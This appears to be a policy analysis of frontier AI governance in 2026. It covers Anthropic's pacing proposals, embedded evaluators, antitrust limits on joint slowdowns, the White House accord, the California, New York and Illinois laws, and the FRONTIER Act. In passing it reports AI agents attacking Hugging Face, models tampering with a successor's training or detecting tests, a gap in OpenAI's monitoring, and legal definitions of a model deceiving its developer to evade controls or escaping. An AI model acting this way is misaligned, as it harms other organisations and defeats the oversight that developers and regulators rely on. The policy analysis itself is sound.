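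Several critics question Amodei's motives. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that a race to the bottom is dangerous but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect established companies from newcomers. A leader gains if everyone slows down and keeps their places, so the criticism is a reasonable objection to the second step. It is a much weaker objection to the first, which exposes Anthropic to inspection and requires nothing of its competitors.

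Amodei also thinks that going first can bring a reward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay that outlines possible legislation, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic uses recruitment to spread its safety practices. When candidates accept a job because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, the scarcity of researchers reduces the disadvantage of moving first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would give its rivals a false picture of what researchers value.

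### Why evaluators want to be inside the company

Outside groups used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious damage while only the developer is using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use, which nobody can learn by questioning the finished model. Some models can also tell when they are being tested.

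Apollo, a research organisation, hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, which supports Apollo's argument. A test of the finished model would also have missed the weakness that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators check specific claims, such as a developer's claim that it monitors every internal use of a new model. The evaluators would try to prove the claim false and publish what they found. This would give them a clearer task than a general instruction to look for danger, though it depends on the developer making claims worth checking.

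### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done about evaluators

Both companies had started but not finished by the end of November. In September Anthropic named Accenture, the consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. The choice was awkward because the two already ran a joint business group and Anthropic would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. It also reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The American Conservative instead describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion, which would be more damaging.

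METR, a non-profit, is a more convincing choice. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI took longer than Anthropic and promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, for a first phase of work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less than employee-like access. The first phase may still lead to fuller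 access, but so far OpenAI has only partly matched Anthropic's pledge.

The companies and evaluators have also argued about who controls the reports. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival.

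Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major redactions. These limits seem reasonable, but information about how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

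Employees also need to be able to talk to the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. One of the two wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator learns much less in a company where employees are afraid to speak.

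### How antitrust law affects a joint slowdown

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can normally slow down by itself for any reason. But if it agrees with its rivals to slow down, a court could treat the deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) explains.

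A safety agreement can be hard to tell from an ordinary cartel. In the two-developer example, the developers earn more if both comply than if both skip, because complying avoids accidents. A cartel that delayed new products to keep prices high would also raise its members' profits, and it could describe the delay as a safety measure.

By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's stated view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

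The consumers may well lose, because several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement. But their case shows a difficulty with conditional commitments. A company's public promise to slow down if its rivals do resembles an offer, and a rival that says yes seems to accept it. An AI developer therefore has to consult its lawyers before making such a promise, a concern Massachusetts did not have when it put such a condition into its 1935 law.

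Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the labs discuss joint limits on pace. Accounts differ on how much protection the industry wants. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls Amodei's request narrow, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

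Officials have been sceptical of the request for an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any lab with a concrete concern to discuss it. All three are quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse.

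Kanter is probably right about most safety cooperation. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning should cover warnings about how AI agents could escape. That reasoning does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop a model or when to release it, which is the part of Amodei's plan that needs help.

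| Possible relief | Could it cover an agreement on pace? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An exemption passed by Congress | Yes | May protect the leading companies from competition |
| Justice Department review of a specific plan | Perhaps | Does not stop private lawsuits |
| New guidance modelled on the 2014 statement | Probably not | Covers shared information, not joint limits |
| A law that limits the pace directly | No agreement is needed | Congress has to decide on the limit |

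The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for some joint research, but Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial. If a statute requires every developer to slow down, as in the last row of the table, none of them has to make a deal with a competitor. Amodei wrote that regulation covering all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would also bind unwilling companies.

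### What the accord asks for

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

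Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that any problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
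4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. It names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who inspects it and, within limits, what they inspect. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because the accord puts no limit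 on speed.

The accord's auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar job and made little measurable difference. The accord is somewhat more specific, because an auditor can at least check whether a model has hacked into another system.

Existing law may give the accord a little more force than its text does. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might consider a company deceptive if it publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one. Nobody has tested this approach with the accord. It would work best for promises that are easy to check, such as hiring an auditor, and badly for vague ones, such as having "robust" controls.

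### What has happened since the signing

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Ferguson is a vice chair. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. It is also considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies.

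After the group's first meeting in mid-October, Clayton said it had set out a way to make sure the companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Dates were set on 3 December, when officials met representatives of all six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed.

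| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor. The minimum standards will be harder to judge because each company appears free to write its own. The deadlines change less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised outside evaluators, than for Meta, whose chief executive, Zuckerberg, had seen no need for an industry-wide slowdown. He welcomed the accord as a significant step. It is easier for him to accept than Amodei's plan because Meta can carry out all four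 layers without slowing down.

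## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states had passed frontier AI laws with penalties by the time companies signed the White House accord, which has none. California acted first, in September 2025, although it had more AI companies to lose than any other state. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026. Fear of driving companies away didn't stop these states from legislating, but it may have weakened their laws, because the duties that would have cost developers the most were removed before the laws took effect.

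### California's first attempt

The California legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a model, a developer needed safety protocols, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check whether customers meant to train a model covered by the bill.

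If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could owe up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat offence.

Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. OpenAI warned its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill put California's place as a global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk". Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California,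 wherever it was headquartered. He was right about this bill, but a founder who expected more like it might still have preferred to start a company elsewhere.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies but did not suggest that any would leave. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The message offers no evidence that he gave in to a threat to leave, though he would have had little reason to admit it if he had.

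Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, doesn't fit well with his signing SB 53 a year later. SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold and reserved its heavier duties for developers with high revenue, so it focused even more on the biggest companies. In his defence, he had commissioned an expert report in the meantime, and a crude threshold does less harm in a law that mostly requires disclosure. But the two bills differ most in how much they require of developers, and that probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

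### How the three laws took shape

SB 53 also started out stricter. To meet opponents' objections, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that had caused harm. Anthropic supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed it unless legislators amended it further, though some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes.

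New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had enacted its law. According to its sponsor, Bores, the original version would have stopped developers from releasing models that their own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that they also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and a section protecting whistleblowers, and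 cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois used the same template but added annual audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Same, plus file a disclosure statement and pay a fee |
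| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risks | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risks |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate cap for repeat violations |
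| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The California terms in the table come from the text of the act in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), and the New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois terms come from the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

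New York goes further than California on deadlines and penalties for repeat violations, but does less for whistleblowers. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, so the state could tighten some requirements without another legislative vote. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Illinois goes further than both states on audits and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), also strengthened internal channels for employees to raise concerns.

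None of the three states tried to attract developers by passing a clearly weaker law than the states before it. But California's law, SB 53, did lead New York to adopt a weaker law than its legislature had first approved. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect". Once one moderate law existed, legislators elsewhere could adopt it with much less opposition than a stricter bill would have faced.

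Developers also prefer similar laws to different ones. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, says that states can create "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, so its support for this approach suggests it finds the common template tolerable. Lehane includes independent audits among the essential elements but warns states against adding much more. If legislators took that advice, the template would in practice limit what states require, even though they are free to exceed it.

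Two other California bills concern who checks AI systems. SB 813 would create the voluntary verification scheme that Thomas contrasts with his own plan. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, where the public could report misconduct. By June 2026, Virginia and Connecticut had enacted a version of the independent verification model, according to CSIS.

### Why moving away doesn't help a developer

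New York's AI law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company in Texas that offers a frontier model to New Yorkers has the same duties as one in Manhattan. A state payroll tax in 1935, by contrast, depended on where people worked. Illinois uses wording similar to New York's for its disclosure statement. California's act defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, wherever it is, and the state can enforce the act against companies that do business in California.

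The Constitution limits a state's power to interfere with commerce elsewhere, but it lets states set many conditions on what people sell within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms are in other states.

A developer could escape all three AI laws only by giving up customers in states with more than a fifth of the American population. Moving its offices would gain it little, because a rival that stayed would have the same duties. The second of the five conditions is whether business can escape the rule, and on that condition frontier AI looks much easier for a state to regulate than employment was in the 1930s.

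New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state, so a developer could keep an unreleased model outside the law by training and using it only elsewhere. This gap is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly ran on an unreleased model.

This reach also reveals a tension in the case against state laws. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* complained in July 2025 that large progressive states would "call the shots for the entire nation, including the red states". That could happen only if developers could not avoid a state's rules by moving, so the same rule can't easily both drive companies out of California and govern them everywhere. R Street's answer is that the real competitor is China, and moving between states would not help an American company compete with it.

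### The California effect

Political scientists use the term "California effect" for cases where one large market's rule becomes general practice elsewhere. The name comes from car emissions. Federal law generally forbids states to set their own emissions limits for new cars, but since 1967 it has let California seek permission to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's limits in place of the federal ones, and more than a dozen have. Carmakers didn't want to lose California's buyers, and they often found it cheaper to build one cleaner car than two versions.

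The effect therefore needs a market too valuable to abandon and a product that is expensive to make in several versions. It can also depend on federal permission. In June 2025 Congress revoked that permission for several of California's newer vehicle rules, and California challenged the revocation in court.

SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and model reports on their websites, where readers in any state can see them. Even xAI published a framework, though Bullock called it bare-bones. This doesn't show that developers would choose to apply a costly California rule nationwide, because they can't publish a document on the internet only for Californians.

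A rule about the model itself would be a better test, though the result would depend on the rule. Duties that apply before or during training would affect all users, because a developer can't train one model to different standards for different states. A rule that requires blocking dangerous answers could affect only one state's users. Companies run most of their models on their own servers and usually know roughly where a user is, so they could add a filter in that state alone. They might not bother, but adding a filter would be much easier than building a second version of a car.

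### Did anyone leave?

No frontier developer appears to have left California or withdrawn a model from the state because of SB 53. Companies do sometimes leave a state over its laws. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, blaming a California law about schools and gender identity. A month later he publicly supported SB 1047, the strictest AI bill any state legislature has passed. One unusual executive doesn't prove much, but his companies' departure isn't evidence that AI safety laws drive business away.

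The lack of departures from California is limited evidence so far, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the New York and Illinois laws have not started yet. SB 53 is also not expensive to follow, and a developer could not avoid it by leaving, so even one that strongly opposed the law would have little reason to go.

The votes are some further evidence about legislators' fears. The California Senate passed an early version of SB 53 37 to 0, and Bores writes that most Republicans and nearly all Democrats in New York's legislature backed his original bill. In the early 1930s, by contrast, unemployment insurance bills often passed one chamber and died in the other. Unlike the Massachusetts law of 1935, none of the three AI laws depends on other states acting first.

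### Lobbying, federal pressure and fear of losing business

Lobbying clearly helped weaken these laws, and fear of losing business to other states may also have contributed. According to the California committee's analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", and CSIS reports that industry opposition defeated requirements for outside evaluation in both California and New York. Companies would fight an expensive rule even if every state had it, so their opposition alone doesn't show that states feared losing business to one another.

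The changes are also more consistent with ordinary lobbying. Lower penalties and the removal of audits help every developer that sells in California, whether it is based in San Francisco or Austin, so they give developers no added reason to locate in San Francisco.

Even if no developer would move away, a state with many of them has another reason to regulate them lightly. If a strict law slows the whole industry, California, which has the most developers, loses jobs and tax revenue, while people everywhere share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Illinois, where none of the leading developers has its headquarters, can require audits and leave other states' companies to pay for them. California's decision to drop audits and Illinois's decision to keep them are consistent with this explanation. They are also consistent with Revesz's warning that a state with market power can make rules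 that are too strict. But three states are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI had come to accept audits by the time Illinois acted.

Utah state representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and publish child-protection plans for popular chatbots that minors might use. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). This sequence doesn't prove that the letter caused the bill's defeat, but it is much better evidence of federal pressure than of fear that developers would avoid Utah. Fiefia, a Republican, beat a sitting state senator in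 a primary that June with 69.5 percent of the vote, so supporting the bill did not ruin his standing with his party's voters.

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* points out that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act shortly after a White House order against state AI laws. Hochul is a Democrat, and a Republican legislature may find it harder to defy a Republican president.

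The clearest signs of concern about business come from legislation on AI discrimination rather than frontier AI. In 2024 Colorado passed an act to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned that it would "create a complex compliance regime" for everyone who develops or deploys AI. He asked Congress to override it, and state legislators later postponed and then rewrote it. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in 2025, arguing that it would discourage investment and job creation in the state.

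Colorado's law would have applied to many ordinary businesses that use AI, such as local employers. These businesses had more to lose than a frontier developer that already publishes its safety framework, and far more of them could complain. A company choosing where to open an office might also avoid a state that regulates how it hires. The experience of Colorado and Virginia therefore supports the fear of moving first on rules that depend on where a business operates, but it is weaker evidence about rules for a handful of developers that sell everywhere.

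### How much the laws ask of developers

By California's own account, SB 53 mostly requires what the major developers already did, and it accepts the system cards that companies already publish with new models. It adds penalties and duties to report incidents and to summarise the risks of models used only inside the company. The act doesn't stop a developer from weakening the framework it requires. A developer that materially changes its framework need only publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause.

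It is also unclear how many developers the laws cover. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in estimates by the research group Epoch AI, all made by OpenAI or xAI. Companies rarely reveal how much computing power they use, so the true number is probably higher, and it is hard for outsiders to check which models exceed the threshold.

The reporting duty may miss some of the incidents that have most worried people. Under SB 53 a "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

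1. Someone gains access to a model's weights or changes or removes them without permission, and the result is death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury.
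4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of the second category. If OpenAI had to report the attack, it was probably only under the fourth category. Whether that category applies is arguable, and depends on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and whether a cybersecurity test counts as a test designed to provoke deception. The public can't see what OpenAI reported, because the state keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

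Audits cost more than disclosure. Illinois requires developers to give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The bill forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules partly address Bullock's concern about auditors whom developers choose and pay, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The auditors' task is similar to that of Responsible Care's auditors. They check whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means following a framework that the developer wrote for itself.

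None of this is likely to cost a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue enough to lose it customers. A ban on releasing dangerous models could make a developer lose customers, because it might have to hold back a finished product for months while its rivals sold theirs. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both contained such a ban, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York removed its ban before the act took effect. The states have been willing to go first with disclosure rules, but it is still unclear whether they would go first with a rule that seriously delayed a product.

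## Federal bills on frontier AI and the fight over state law

California, New York and Illinois have written frontier AI laws while Congress has not, and since 2025 people in Washington have argued over whether to override such laws. Many on both sides say they want a "federal standard", but they mean opposite policies by it. In 2025 it usually meant stopping states from regulating AI and putting little or nothing in place of their laws. By late 2026 it could also mean imposing federal duties on frontier developers while leaving states free to demand more. Congress had enacted neither version by December 2026.

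### Overriding state laws without replacing them

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, calls this moratorium unprecedented because it covered so much state law and replaced it with nothing. Congress had removed both state and federal rules in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, but only those on airlines' rates, routes and services. Supporters cut the moratorium to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, but the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried and failed that November to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

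President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding. It gives states a financial reason not to legislate, unlike the tax offset of 1935, which encouraged them to. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

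In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The courts have not settled the question. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's act, but Broadband Breakfast reports that the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have sped up the rewrite, although Colorado's governor had disliked the act since he signed it.

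### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order giving federal agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to create a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

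Participation is voluntary, so if one company delayed a launch to let officials finish their tests, a rival that had declined to take part could launch before it. The order therefore does not help a developer that fears moving first, though it gives the government a chance to learn what the models can do.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A single bill might have gone to eight House committees, so they split most of the draft into 11 smaller bills and put the safety rules for frontier developers into a separate one (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four co-sponsors.

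The safety rules changed a good deal in those seven weeks. The June terms below come from Tech Times and from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and the July terms from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. "Very large" ones, above $5 billion and $10 billion, have further duties |
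| Federal overseer | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors check compliance every six months | Auditors check large developers' compliance every year. Licensed verifiers also judge whether very large developers' safeguards are adequate |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risks |
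| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate how developers build models | New duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting |
| Expiry | Audits, transparency duties and preemption all end after three years | None |

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has stricter reporting rules than the California law it would displace. California requires developers to report a stolen model or a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The bill drops that condition, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

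The penalties are also larger than California's. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. That is about 22 percent of average annual revenue for a developer that has just entered the "very large" group, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, but less than 1 percent for a company that earns $40 billion a year.

The coverage rule would exempt a company that spent billions on training but had less than $50 million in revenue from the audits, even if it ran a dangerous model internally. Anthropic's own draft bill would close this gap. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind the draft covers any company that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

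In the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan also left out the June draft's protections for employees who report safety problems. The bill sets up a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report an incident, but an employee could lose their job for using it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, calls the omission odd because the bill creates this channel.

### Judging whether safeguards are good enough

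Auditors in Illinois, and those the White House accord calls for, mostly check whether a company follows its own plan. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. At a 3 percent chance, the expected loss is $300 billion, and it fails. A verifier would have to tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance for an event that has never happened, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The definition also lets a developer justify more danger by promising more benefit.

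If a verifier finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must send this opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted version of the original assessment. The bill penalises a developer that skips these steps or lies about them, but not one that honestly answers that little will change and then releases the model.

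Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with a company that has a strong incentive to release it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Both point to the same weakness, which the under secretary could partly fix by setting demanding minimum requirements for safety frameworks, because the bill obliges large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

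### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a frontier AI model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No American official now has this power. The term means a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait.
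2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order based on a written finding.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only on a new finding.

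Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review the order until it became final, so a developer might have to stop for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the case. Wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds.

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, instead of letting the department do so itself. The threshold is about the same as in the House bill, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, yet his company's draft makes a dangerous model harder to stop than the House bill does. This is defensible, because a commerce secretary who could close a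 laboratory for six weeks without a judge's approval could also use the threat to punish a company that had annoyed the president.

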